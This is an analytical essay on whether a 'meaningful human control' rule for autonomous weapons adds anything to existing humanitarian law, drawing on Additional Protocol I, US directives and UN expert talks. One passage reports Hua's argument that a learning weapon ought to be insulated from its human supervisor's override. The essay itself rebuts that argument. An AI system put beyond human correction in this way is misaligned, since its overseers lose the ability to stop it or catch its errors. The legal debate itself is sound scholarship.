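# Whether a human control requirement for weapons adds anything to existing humanitarian law

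## The existing rules on attack and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Navies have used one such weapon, the Phalanx, for decades. It is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. Once a sailor switches it to automatic mode, its radar searches the sky, its computer checks the speed and heading of approaching objects, and the gun fires at any that fit preset criteria. Crews leave the firing to the machine because a missile can cross the last few kilometres in seconds. They can still switch the gun off, but they don't approve each burst.

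Letting a weapon select and strike targets by itself works tolerably well in defending warships, because almost anything that flies straight at a warship at great speed is a missile. The same arrangement raises more concern in a drone that circles over a town for hours and strikes any vehicle of a certain shape. Many governments and campaigners want an international rule that people keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, by which they mean a sufficient degree of control over the weapon and the force it applies. The United States, several other states and some military lawyers reply that the law of war already settles how much human involvement an attack needs.

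### Where the category begins and ends

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes, nearly word for word, from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), an internal directive on how the American military develops and uses such weapons. The definition includes weapons that operators can override, as long as the weapons can select and engage targets without further input. It therefore covers the Phalanx in automatic mode, but not a drone whose crew picks each target remotely.

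The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classes a missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has already chosen as "semi-autonomous", because a person has decided what to hit and the machine does the tracking and steering. The person may also choose a discrete group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too general. An officer who sends a missile against a column that scouts have just reported has therefore selected the targets. If the officer instead sends it to find any tank of a given model in the next valley, the missile selects the targets.

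Diplomats often use a narrower term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and disagree about what it covers. Michael Meier (2016), speaking for the United States in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, said that the talks concerned only future weapons and that existing defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis were not "lethal autonomous weapons". Other states defined the term broadly enough to include simple computer-aided weapons already in service. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still complaining in July that no one can agree on what the words mean.

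### The duties that attackers already have

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions in attack requires attackers to take all feasible steps to verify targets, limit civilian harm and stop an attack that proves unlawful.

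Under these rules, the captain of that warship has to know whether the gun can tell an incoming missile, which is a lawful target, from an airliner, which is not. If a crowded ferry lies in the line of fire, the captain has to weigh the danger to its passengers against the value of stopping the missile. Before switching the gun to automatic, the captain ought to check civilian air traffic and station someone near the off switch. Most of this happens before the gun fires. With an autonomous weapon, the legal judgments tend to come earlier, when someone decides to switch it on in a given place for a given period.

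Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, states these rules in detail. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to it, but the basic duties still bind them as customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it.

Article 36 of the treaty also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to check whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Many states that object to a new rule on human control point to these legal reviews as the proper safeguard. But reviews apply existing law, so they can enforce a requirement of human control only if the law already contains one. Outsiders also find it hard to learn what reviewers decide. Britain, for example, keeps its reviews confidential.

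### Where "meaningful human control" came from

A small British organisation named after that treaty article, Article 36, popularised the phrase. It came out of a dispute over British policy, the subject of the organisation's paper *Killer Robots* (2013). In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a Ministry of Defence doctrine note published two years earlier had described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports back to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be a small technical step, and "entirely legal" provided the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles and the rules of engagement.

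Article 36 concluded that "human control" by itself promised very little. Nobody imagines a weapon for which no human being ever sets any parameters, so a government could keep Lord Astor's promise and still field weapons that choose their own targets. Hence the adjective. The group asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and listed what this would need at a minimum:

- The operator and the planners have adequate information about the target area, about why a particular object has come up as a target, about the aims of the mission and about the effects the weapon will have there.
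- A person starts the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

The group accepted that one attack may include several target objects, and it did not demand a human decision for every shot. It noted that people defend ship-mounted guns like the Phalanx as lawful because the operator understands what the sensor reacts to and controls where and for how long it is active. The group was worried about a weapon that goes from one attack to the next when each attack needs its own timely assessment of the target and the surroundings.

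The paper appeared on 23 April 2013, the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition against such weapons, held its launch in London. Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) announced both. The phrase then spread quickly, but the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, over certain of its functions or over each attack. These demands differ, because a crew might have excellent control over starting, stopping and steering a weapon yet know almost nothing about the people near its next target.

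*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by the political scientist Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, sets out two premises behind the demand for human control. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer gives the signal, without clearly understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any real sense. Almost everything between those two cases is unsettled, as the campaigners have openly acknowledged. In a background paper from the same month, Article 36 described "meaningful" as mainly a sign that states still had to define the control they wanted. It argued that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would have been just as vague until somebody defined them. Critics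 of the phrase tend to treat this acknowledgement as an admission that the phrase is flawed.

### The American alternative

The United States used different wording in its directive of November 2012, issued five months before the British paper. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment".

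The Department of Defense directive also required realistic testing against opponents who adapt, controls that trained operators can easily understand, and weapons that end an engagement within the time commanders intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Some weapons could go through the ordinary approval process, including supervised ones that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks and do not select people as targets. Most other autonomous weapons needed the consent of three senior officials before development and again before fielding. If there was an urgent military need, the deputy secretary could waive nearly all the conditions of that senior review, but never the legal review. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and Meier told the Geneva meeting that it does not encourage them either.

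The 2023 version reorganised much of this but, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted, kept the central wording on human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity of the original.

"Judgment" and "control" differ slightly in meaning. Human judgment is the decisions people make about whether and how to use force. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) describes control as the mechanism that carries those decisions into the workings of the machine. A commander may soundly judge in the morning that a strike is lawful but be unable to stop it at noon, when a bus has pulled up beside the target. American officials prefer "judgment" partly because it also covers earlier stages. Meier argued that the relationship between people and the machine extends through a weapon's whole development and use, not just the moment of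 engaging a target. He added that many delegations found "meaningful human control" subjective and hard to understand. The phrase "appropriate levels" is about as open to that complaint.

### Where states argue about it

Most of this argument takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. After three years of informal expert meetings, the parties agreed at their 2016 review conference to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons. British campaigners had lobbied for this, as they recalled in UNA-UK's *UK leadership required to control "killer robots"*. The GGE first met in November 2017. It also works by consensus and can only make recommendations.

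At the parties' latest review conference last month, nearly 100 countries wanted negotiations on a binding ban, and the United States was among those that opposed such a mandate, according to a news report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The parties compromised by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to a wire report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed this as a mandate to begin drafting. Delegates now have about two years to decide whether the text should include a sentence about human control, and what effect it would have.

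### The question

Do the existing duties already fix how much human involvement an attack needs?

In March 2013, before the campaign began, a member of parliament asked whether the British government would call for a ban on weapons that set and engage targets by themselves. The foreign office minister Alistair Burt replied that existing IHL was sufficient to regulate their use. The organisation Article 36 responded that if the government thinks current law already rules out such weapons, it loses nothing by supporting a treaty that makes this explicit, and if it thinks current law permits them, a new rule would change the law.

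The two camps agree on more than this exchange suggests. The advocacy group Article 36 reads the existing law as requiring human legal judgment over each attack, since Additional Protocol I places its duties on those who "plan or decide upon" one. But it argues that the law does not make clear enough how much judgment is needed, or how much time and area a single "attack" can cover. The Protocol sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres for one decision. A defender of the existing law can reply that this is deliberate, because the captain at sea and the drone crew over the town face different risks, and the general duties can account for both without a fixed limit.

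Two objections to the proposed requirement follow from that defence. The redundancy objection is that a human control requirement only repeats existing duties. The circularity objection is that the requirement's supporters define "meaningful" control as whatever control makes a weapon's use lawful, so the term gives no guidance.

Supporters of a human control requirement reply with three main arguments, based on dignity, accountability and predictability. The dignity argument concerns what a person is owed when a weapon is about to kill them, even if the killing is lawful. The accountability argument concerns who answers for an attack that goes wrong, and the predictability argument concerns whether the people who launch a weapon can foresee what it will do. Each argument succeeds only if the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions leave out something it covers, so the analysis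 should start with the text of those duties.

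## What the treaty text requires of people who plan and decide attacks

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions attackers must take to protect civilians. It does not mention weapons that find their own targets or use the word "control", so readers have to look at what the article requires people to do, and when, to work out how much human involvement the law demands.

The Israeli Harpy NG is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area its operators have chosen and dives on enemy radars that match preset parameters. It can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. Suppose an officer releases a munition of this kind at six in the morning over a district measuring twenty kilometres by twenty. Its sensors detect only radar signals. It will attack the first air-defence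 radar it detects, or destroy itself at three in the afternoon if it detects none. The district is mostly farmland, with one town and a small civilian airfield. Intelligence staff believe the enemy is moving several radars around the district but don't know where any of them will be.

### Article 57, clause by clause

The article opens with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, which covers more than attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets these treaties, explained in its 1987 commentary that "military operations" include any movement or activity of the armed forces with a view to combat. The duty therefore applies to the officer well before six o'clock, but whether it still requires anything of the officer at noon is disputed.

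The more specific duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the drafting conference, the Swiss complained that this phrase might burden junior soldiers with responsibilities that belonged to their superiors, and said they would read it as covering high commands only. Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden raised similar concerns. But according to the ICRC commentary that Jensen quotes, most delegations wanted a single provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide the fate of civilians. A paper from a roundtable in Sanremo, published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), also rejects the Swiss reading. It says the duty to take a precaution falls on whoever has the authority and the practical ability to take it. In the example, that means the officer and the staff who drew the box and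 chose the nine hours.

People who plan and decide attacks must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military. Under Article 52, an object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Nobody knows which radar the munition will find, so the officer has to verify a category of radars rather than one radar in a photograph. The officer needs to know whether only military radars emit the signal that the munition looks for or the airfield's radar emits something close to it, and how often the munition confused the two in testing. The officer has to establish this before six o'clock, and the findings must remain true until three.

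The planners must also choose means and methods of attack that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. The officer should compare the munition with other ways of silencing the radars, such as waiting until scouts have located one. A box that leaves out the town would be safer, as would three hours instead of nine, or a version with a data link that lets someone call the munition off. The officer must take a safer option if it is feasible. Other treaties define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including both humanitarian and military considerations, so the officer may reject an option that would defeat the purpose of the attack.

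Under the proportionality rule, planners must not launch an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm. The officer has to weigh a range of possible strikes, from a radar on an empty hill to a radar behind the town's school. Lawfulness depends on what the officer could expect, so a bad outcome does not by itself make the attack unlawful. There is no formula for "excessive", so at six o'clock the officer has to decide how much danger to civilians destroying a radar would justify, without knowing where the radar or the civilians will be. Under Article 57, if several objectives offer a similar advantage, attackers must also pick the one that endangers civilians least. A munition that detects two radars at once will follow its programming, so a person must have considered that choice beforehand as well. The article also requires advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless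 circumstances do not permit it, an exception that an officer hunting mobile radars would probably claim.

The duty to cancel or suspend applies after the decision to attack. It arises if it "becomes apparent" that the objective is not a military one or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause is in the passive voice and does not name who must act. If the enemy parks a radar beside a town's market, an officer with a live picture and a data link must make a fresh judgment and act on it. If the munition sends nothing back, nothing becomes apparent to anyone, and it is hard to tell from the wording whether the officer has broken the rule or never triggered it.

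### Duties on people, but no required act at the moment of firing

In three working papers for the GGE, American officials have argued that these rules bind people but do not prescribe any human act at the moment a weapon fires. The 2017 paper, which the Department of Defense publishes, starts from the premise that states and persons have legal duties and machines have none. When critics object, as they often do, that no computer could judge proportionality, American officials reply that the law only requires people to use the weapon in a discriminate and proportionate way. Armies have used homing missiles for many years, and nobody has required the missiles to determine whether their targets were lawful.

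The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) separates judgment from control. An operator who reflexively approves whatever the system recommends exercises little judgment, even with manual control over every part of the weapon. Roff and Moyes had used nearly the same example to show that pressing a button is not real control. The two sides seem to agree on the problem but use different names for it. The American paper adds that existing treaties do not try to increase human control as such, and that control should not be an end in itself.

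The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) comes closest to addressing the loitering munition. It distinguishes weapons that help to hit a target the operator has chosen, systems that inform the operator's choice, and weapons whose specific targets the operator does not know when activating them. Its examples of the last kind are a system that shoots down incoming rockets and a field of anti-tank mines at a mountain pass. On this account, commanders can satisfy distinction by intending to hit only military objectives with a weapon that does so reliably, and proportionality by judging that the risk to civilians from activating the weapon is not excessive. They must still take further precautions where feasible, such as warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms. By this test, an officer with good test data, a thinly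 populated district and a self-destruct timer has probably done most of what the law requires by six o'clock.

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, gives this view a philosophical basis. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and Wood argues that only agents can act. A munition carries out a process that a person has started, as a shell follows its trajectory, so it never attacks anyone. Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilian staff inside. Wood stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood argues that using the drone does not breach distinction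 even when it shoots a janitor, because the officer directed it at the command centre. On this account, the duty to minimise harm would make it illegal to use the bomb instead.

That conclusion about which weapon to choose is persuasive if the numbers are right, but the reasoning about distinction is weaker. The bomb kills the janitor for being near the target, whereas the drone selects the janitor as a target. Wood can count the drone killing as incidental only by treating the whole building as the thing attacked. This works partly because one building is small. If an officer may treat a whole district the same way, every mistaken target in the district becomes incidental too.

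Jensen goes further than the American papers, arguing that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that a machine may one day perform it as well as people or better. This reading is hard to reconcile with the phrase "those who plan or decide". It also departs from the 2018 United States paper, which states that the commander must make the legal judgments.

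### Control over the weapon's effects

The ICRC finds a requirement of control in the same clauses, but not the kind that critics usually attack. In September 2026 its delegate told the GGE that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). The delegate said this requirement follows from existing rules rather than adding a new one, because users must already be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons.

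Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The proportionality rule implies that people must be able to anticipate an attack's effects, because it requires them to weigh the expected harm. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac similarly argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that lawful use depends on people being able to foresee a weapon's effects, keep its operation within the rules, and trace what it did back to particular people.

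They do not think this settles how much human involvement an attack needs. They say governments and experts disagree about whether IHL regulates only effects or also requires people to make the judgments. On the first view, armed forces may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. On the second, some mixtures are unlawful however well they perform.

Israel's delegate took the first of these positions at the same GGE session, arguing that IHL does not require a human determination and that any text should focus on the lawful outcome. That is hard to reconcile with Article 57, most of which concerns how people conduct an attack. An officer who does not verify the target when doing so is feasible has breached the article, even if the munition happens to hit a radar in an empty field. The British delegate made a stronger argument, pointing out that Article 57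 requires judgments about expected effects and anticipated military advantage, which armed forces then implement through measures of control.

Under the ICRC's reading, limits on the loitering munition's search area and flight time are conditions of a lawful attack. If nobody can reasonably predict what will be in the district after noon, the officer should not set the timer for three. American officials could accept most of this, since their own papers recommend geographic limits and thorough testing, but they would describe these measures as ways of meeting the duties and would object to calling them a standard of control.

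### A human judgment for each attack

Human Rights Watch and the organisation Article 36 think that only people can make these judgments, and that they must make them for each attack. Their case is strongest on the word "excessive". Military advantage has no unit of measurement, and it changes during the fighting. A radar that covers the enemy's retreat may be valuable in the morning and worth nothing by the afternoon. No programmer can specify in advance how many civilian deaths destroying a radar would justify. Boulanin and colleagues report that states and experts who share this view make a similar point about the rule that attackers must presume a person to be a civilian in case of doubt, because applying it requires an understanding of the context. They also deny that a fail-safe or a self-destruct timer can replace the evaluation that the treaty article requires of "those who plan or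 decide".

The argument that only people can judge proportionality is a good answer to Jensen, who would let a machine do the analysis. It is less effective against the American papers, which already leave that judgment to the commander. It requires a person to judge proportionality but does not settle when. Boulanin and colleagues note that some supporters of this view conclude that the user must assess proportionality before the attack, because the weapon cannot do so later. The officer in the example does this at six o'clock. To get a stricter rule than the American one, the campaigners need "each attack" to mean something fairly small.

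### How large one attack may be

Article 49 does not specify where an attack begins or ends. Suppose the officer releases six munitions over the district instead of one. The staff expect five of them to find radars in open country, and the sixth to find a minor radar beside a clinic, where fifteen people would die. If this is one attack, the officer weighs fifteen deaths against six radars. If it is six attacks, one of them would kill fifteen people to destroy a minor radar, and is probably unlawful. Several states, including Britain, declared on joining the Protocol that they measure military advantage over the attack as a whole, so it matters a great deal how much counts as one attack.

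Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways to date the beginning of an attack. The first dates it from when the weapon directly endangers a person or object. That might be when the munition selects a radar, or when it starts searching, since everything in the district is then potentially in danger. The second dates it from the human act that sets the attack off. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines treats placing a mine as using it, and the nearest equivalent for an autonomous weapon is activation. Under the first method, the attack could end when the munition destroys itself, runs out of ammunition or stops searching. If the officer changes the target profile in mid-flight, that may count as a new attack, which presumably needs a new assessment.

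The United States paper of 2019, by contrast, applies the duties to "attacks" and not to firing or activation as such. One firing may be only part of an attack, and activation may not be an attack at all. This makes sense for a ship's gun that sailors switch on and that never fires, but it fits poorly with Wood's claim that a munition cannot attack. If that is so and the release at six was not an attack, then nobody attacked the radar that blew up at noon. One of the two claims has to be dropped in such a case. The easiest solution is to say that the officer attacked by releasing the munition, and that the attack lasts as long as the munition is searching for a target.

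Under that account, one decision can cover nine hours and 400 square kilometres. The definition of an attack sets no upper limit, so any limit has to come from the other duties. Wood accepts that a weapon without limits in time and space could gravely endanger large areas, and would rely on precautions and proportionality to rule out such uses. That may well work, but it depends on the planner being honest about how quickly a forecast becomes outdated.

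The Protocol does set one limit on size in Article 51, which prohibits a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. The officer therefore cannot defend a strike in the town by calling the whole town the target. It is less clear that the rule requires a separate human decision for each radar, because the obvious danger of treating a town as one target is that the houses between the radars will be destroyed, and a munition that dives only on radars does not do that. The rule does not apply outside populated areas. American officials give the example of a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, where the area itself is a military objective, as it might be for artillery. Boulanin and colleagues report that some governments go much further and presume that any person or object in a defined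 zone of heavy fighting is a legitimate target.

In the ICRC's reading, the size of an attack depends on what its planners can foresee. Its delegate wanted to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as the radars in the example. A school that soldiers occupy as a headquarters is military only by use and becomes civilian again when they leave. The delegate also wanted to restore the draft's limit on the number of engagements, but acknowledged that the draft measures set no maximum area or duration. The officer would therefore still have to decide whether nine hours is too long.

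The campaigners can point to the word "specific" in Article 51, which prohibits attacks not directed at a specific military objective. If each radar is a specific objective, perhaps each strike is an attack that somebody must decide upon. But by the same reasoning, every detonation of an anti-tank mine would be an attack that needs its own decision, even though nobody who lays a mine knows which tank will set it off and nobody makes a new decision when one does. States did not treat detonations this way when they wrote detailed rules for mines in 1996. The text supports the campaigners' concern about attacks that extend across towns and last for hours, but it does not define an attack as narrowly as their rule requires.

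### Whether the duty of care continues after launch

The word "constant" in "constant care" looks like the best textual argument for keeping a person in touch with the weapon. The Tallinn Manual, an unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations, records its experts' unanimous view that constant care requires "situational awareness at all times, not merely during the preparatory stage". Jensen, one of those experts, infers that operators must make sure that an autonomous system can itself exercise constant care. Finland's delegate told the GGE that a weapon's onboard intelligence can abort an attack after the crew no longer can. This could be true of a munition with good cameras, but the one in the example detects only radar signals, so it cannot detect the market.

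Several governments resist any general duty to supervise. Some object that it could make "fire and forget" missiles unlawful, since nobody can recall them after launch. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to intervene meaningfully. These are fair objections to a rule of continuous control, but they are less convincing when applied to the munition over the district, because far more can change around a target in nine hours than in the seconds a missile takes to arrive.

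Norway's delegate made a narrower claim, that a determination before activation is sometimes enough, but the duty of constant care requires people to reassess as circumstances change. The delegate said this does not mean constant direct control, but that when the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. Boulanin and colleagues found a similar assumption behind most states' views in 2021, that the legal assessment must come closer to the use of force as the surroundings become more changeable and populated.

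American officials accept part of this. The Department of Defense paper acknowledges that it might be feasible to monitor a weapon and stop it if it malfunctions or circumstances change. The 2018 United States paper gives the example of a ceasefire agreed after an attack is authorised but before the strike. It classes the strike as an unintended engagement, even though the target was authorised. The 2012 American directive guards against such strikes with its rule on ending engagements in time, but that rule is a design policy. In the American view, the legal duty extends only to what is feasible.

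The dispute is about when to measure feasibility. If it is measured from release, an officer who has released a munition with no data link cannot feasibly monitor it and has no further obligation. If it is measured from the planning stage, the officer should have asked at five o'clock whether a munition with a link was available. Pakistan's delegate identified the underlying problem by distinguishing care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act, since a commander might take every care with a weapon that nobody can stop.

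Wood points out that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them, so it expects less of a pilot than of an infantryman who can see the wounded. But Article 57 seems to prevent an officer from lowering the standard by picking a weapon that sends no information back, because the choice of means is itself one of the precautions it requires. The Department of Defense paper denies the more general claim that states must use "smart" weapons whenever they have them. A data link may also be of no use where the enemy is jamming radio signals.

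The text therefore supports a duty to look again where that is feasible. The IIHL paper describes precautions in roughly this way, as usually continuing until the attack and sometimes during it. The officer could reasonably keep a link to the munition and have somebody watch the district, or shrink the box and the flight time until nothing important is likely to change. Sending a munition over the town for nine hours with no link, when a safer option was available, would be hard to defend even on the American reading.

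## Whether the requirement is redundant or circular, tested on cases

The treaty text doesn't specify how long one decision may cover or how often someone must review it. A human control requirement could settle such points, or it could restate the duties that left them open. Critics see a dilemma for supporters. If "meaningful human control" means whatever control IHL already demands, putting it in a treaty changes nothing, and commanders must still consult the existing duties to learn how much control is enough. If it means something more, it forbids some attacks that are lawful today, and supporters need a reason for this that the existing duties don't supply.

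*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes two schools of thought among people who use the phrase. One school treats human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with the law of war. The other treats it as a new legal principle alongside distinction and proportionality, so that a weapon without it would be illegal even if people could use it within every existing rule. Horowitz and Scharre did not choose between the schools, but they asked what problem such a weapon would pose. The answers they found in the literature roughly match the arguments from accountability, dignity and predictability.

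Their own definition shows how easily the phrase becomes circular. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions, to have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, and to have a properly tested weapon and proper training. Nobody can tell how much information is "enough" without first knowing what the law requires. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* argues that a similar element in other definitions is redundant because the law of war already requires combatants to know about the location, the target and the weapon's effects. The demand for testing and training holds up better, because an army can check whether it has trained its crews without settling any legal question.

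Vagueness is a different fault from circularity, and Crootof (2016) is willing to defend it in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*. Existing law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Both terms are clear at the extremes, but states can dispute the cases in between. Crootof suggests adding a similar prohibition on weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, and expects states to work out its meaning as they apply it in their legal reviews. Crootof adds the condition that states must treat distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as a floor and reject any reading of "control" that puts soldiers and civilians at greater risk.

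### What each standard forbids

These positions are easier to compare by what they would forbid. The table applies three standards to four cases. The first standard is the existing duties, and the second is control defined as whatever makes a use lawful. The third has content of its own. It consists of three minimum conditions proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons. A commander must be fully aware of the target area and able to react to changes there, somebody must take an active part in the attack with enough time to deliberate about the target, and there must be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. The cases are illustrations, and their numbers are invented.

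| Case | Existing duties | Control defined as legality | ICRAC's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles | Lawful after proper checks | Enough control | Not enough: no time to deliberate |
| A munition that nobody can recall hunts radars for 72 hours over 500 square kilometres of empty desert | Lawful if the desert stays empty | Enough control | Not enough: no awareness and no way to abort |
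| A system misidentifies 1% of its targets, where crews misidentify 3% | Lawful, and perhaps the better choice | Enough control | Not enough if the system attacks without a person deliberating |
| An officer approves every strike unread | Unlawful, unless other people have done the checking | Not enough, with the same exception | Not enough |

The two middle columns agree in every row, and would agree in any other case, because supporters of the legality definition use the existing duties to decide what it permits. The circularity objection is correct against a definition of this kind. The interesting rows are those where ICRAC's conditions and the existing duties disagree.

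### The ship's gun and the empty desert

The gun counts mostly against ICRAC's definition of human control. At least 30 countries have supervised defensive systems of this general kind, according to Horowitz and Scharre, and a crew has no time to deliberate about a missile that is seconds away. Crootof objects that demanding active participation here could expose troops to needless danger. Horowitz and Scharre add that commanders have lacked a perfect live picture of the target area since at least the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be called back. ICRAC's definition would therefore rule out even a sling, so it does not identify what is new about autonomous weapons. This objection leaves more careful definitions intact, and most supporters of human control can accept it, since the organisation Article 36 never asked for a human decision on each shot.

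The desert case is harder for supporters of the requirement. The munition reacts only to radar signals, and in this example only the enemy has radars there. A data link would often be a feasible precaution, but here it would protect no civilians because nobody lives in the area or crosses it.

A test that the military lawyer Alan Schuller proposed in 2017 also permits the munition. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua 2020) explains the test and adopts most of it. If people can reasonably predict that a weapon will comply with IHL, it needs no further approval before it attacks. Programming alone may provide the control, and designers can also limit the damage through the weapon's physical capabilities. Designers may not delegate so much to the computer that people can no longer ensure that the weapon meets the test.

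Schuller's test defines control by legality, but it is still useful because it directs engineers to measure the behaviour that matters for IHL and to worry less about the rest, such as the exact route a munition flies. However, it cannot forbid an attack that a competent reading of the existing duties would allow.

ICRAC's conditions forbid the desert attack, so their supporters need to justify forbidding it. They might point out that some of the enemy soldiers operating the radars could surrender or be wounded within the three days. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, want a person to approve attacks on crewed targets even in deserts and on the high seas, partly so that somebody can check for this. But IHL already protects people who have surrendered or can no longer fight, so this reason isn't new, and it doesn't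 apply if the radars are uncrewed.

Supporters might instead doubt that the desert will stay empty for as long as 72 hours, since herders move and refugees take unexpected routes. That doubt is sensible, but planners who ought to share it would already breach their existing duties if they launched anyway.

A ceasefire, an example from the American paper of 2018, provides a better reason. If the two sides agree to one on the second day, nobody can stop the munition from destroying a radar on the third. No civilian is hurt, but the war may start again. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a communication channel between people and their weapons guards against such runaway escalation. Distinction and proportionality do not cover that danger. Critics can answer that commanders have strong reasons of their own to want weapons that stop when the war stops. Horowitz and Scharre accept that armed forces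 generally avoid weapons they cannot control, but warn that tolerance for risk varies and that competition could push some states to accept less control. The ceasefire example supports a recall requirement, although it has more to do with keeping the peace than with the conduct of an attack. Any further reason to forbid the desert munition would have to come from dignity, accountability or predictability.

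### The system that makes fewer mistakes than its crew

In a thousand attacks, the system in the third case would hit 10 wrong targets and the crews would hit 30. A rule that kept the choice with the crews would therefore lead to 20 more mistaken attacks. Crootof's floor excludes such a rule. Crootof compares a precision-guided munition with a piloted bomber. The bomber keeps a person closer to the attack, but the munition is often safer for both sides, because it keeps the attacker's troops at a distance and is accurate enough to allow less force.

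Hua goes further, arguing that the best weapon may be one that no person can override. In the example, a future learning weapon selects target X, and striking it will cause ten civilian casualties. A human supervisor finds this choice counterintuitive and switches to target Y, which looks more lawful because it fits a familiar pattern. Hua writes that striking Y causes fewer than ten casualties, but this must be a slip, because the argument works only if it causes more. Hua concludes that the duty of constant care would require people to insulate the weapon from its supervisor.

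The conclusion follows only because Hua has stipulated that the weapon is right. If the supervisor has noticed something the weapon missed, the same override saves lives. Before the strike, people can judge which situation they are in only by the past record of weapons and supervisors in similar conditions. Hua also accepts that learning weapons may be hard to predict and impossible to explain, which makes it harder to know when an old record still applies. Hua's article quotes the law professor Peter Margulies, who is more cautious and calls it "an empirical question" whether human input protects civilians or adds to the risk.

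Error rates also don't show how serious the errors are. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which researchers got image-recognition systems to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, mistakes that a person would easily avoid. Suppose that the crews' 30 mistakes kill one civilian each. Nine of the system's ten mistakes also kill one civilian each, but the tenth hits a bus and kills all forty people on board. The system has then made a third as many mistakes but killed 49 people instead of 30, so a commander who compared only the error rates would choose the weapon that killed more civilians.

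Commanders could also use the system and the crews together. People could review the system's proposed targets and catch some of its stranger mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend roughly this, noting that people and machines fail in different ways. If reviewers stopped half the mistakes in this example, including the bus, only five wrong attacks would remain.

But this reply brings back the redundancy objection. The duty of precautions already requires any feasible human check that reduces civilian harm, and it is hard to see why a humanitarian rule should demand a check that increases that harm. Crootof's proposal seems to face the same objection, because it does not require human control whenever that control is dangerous.

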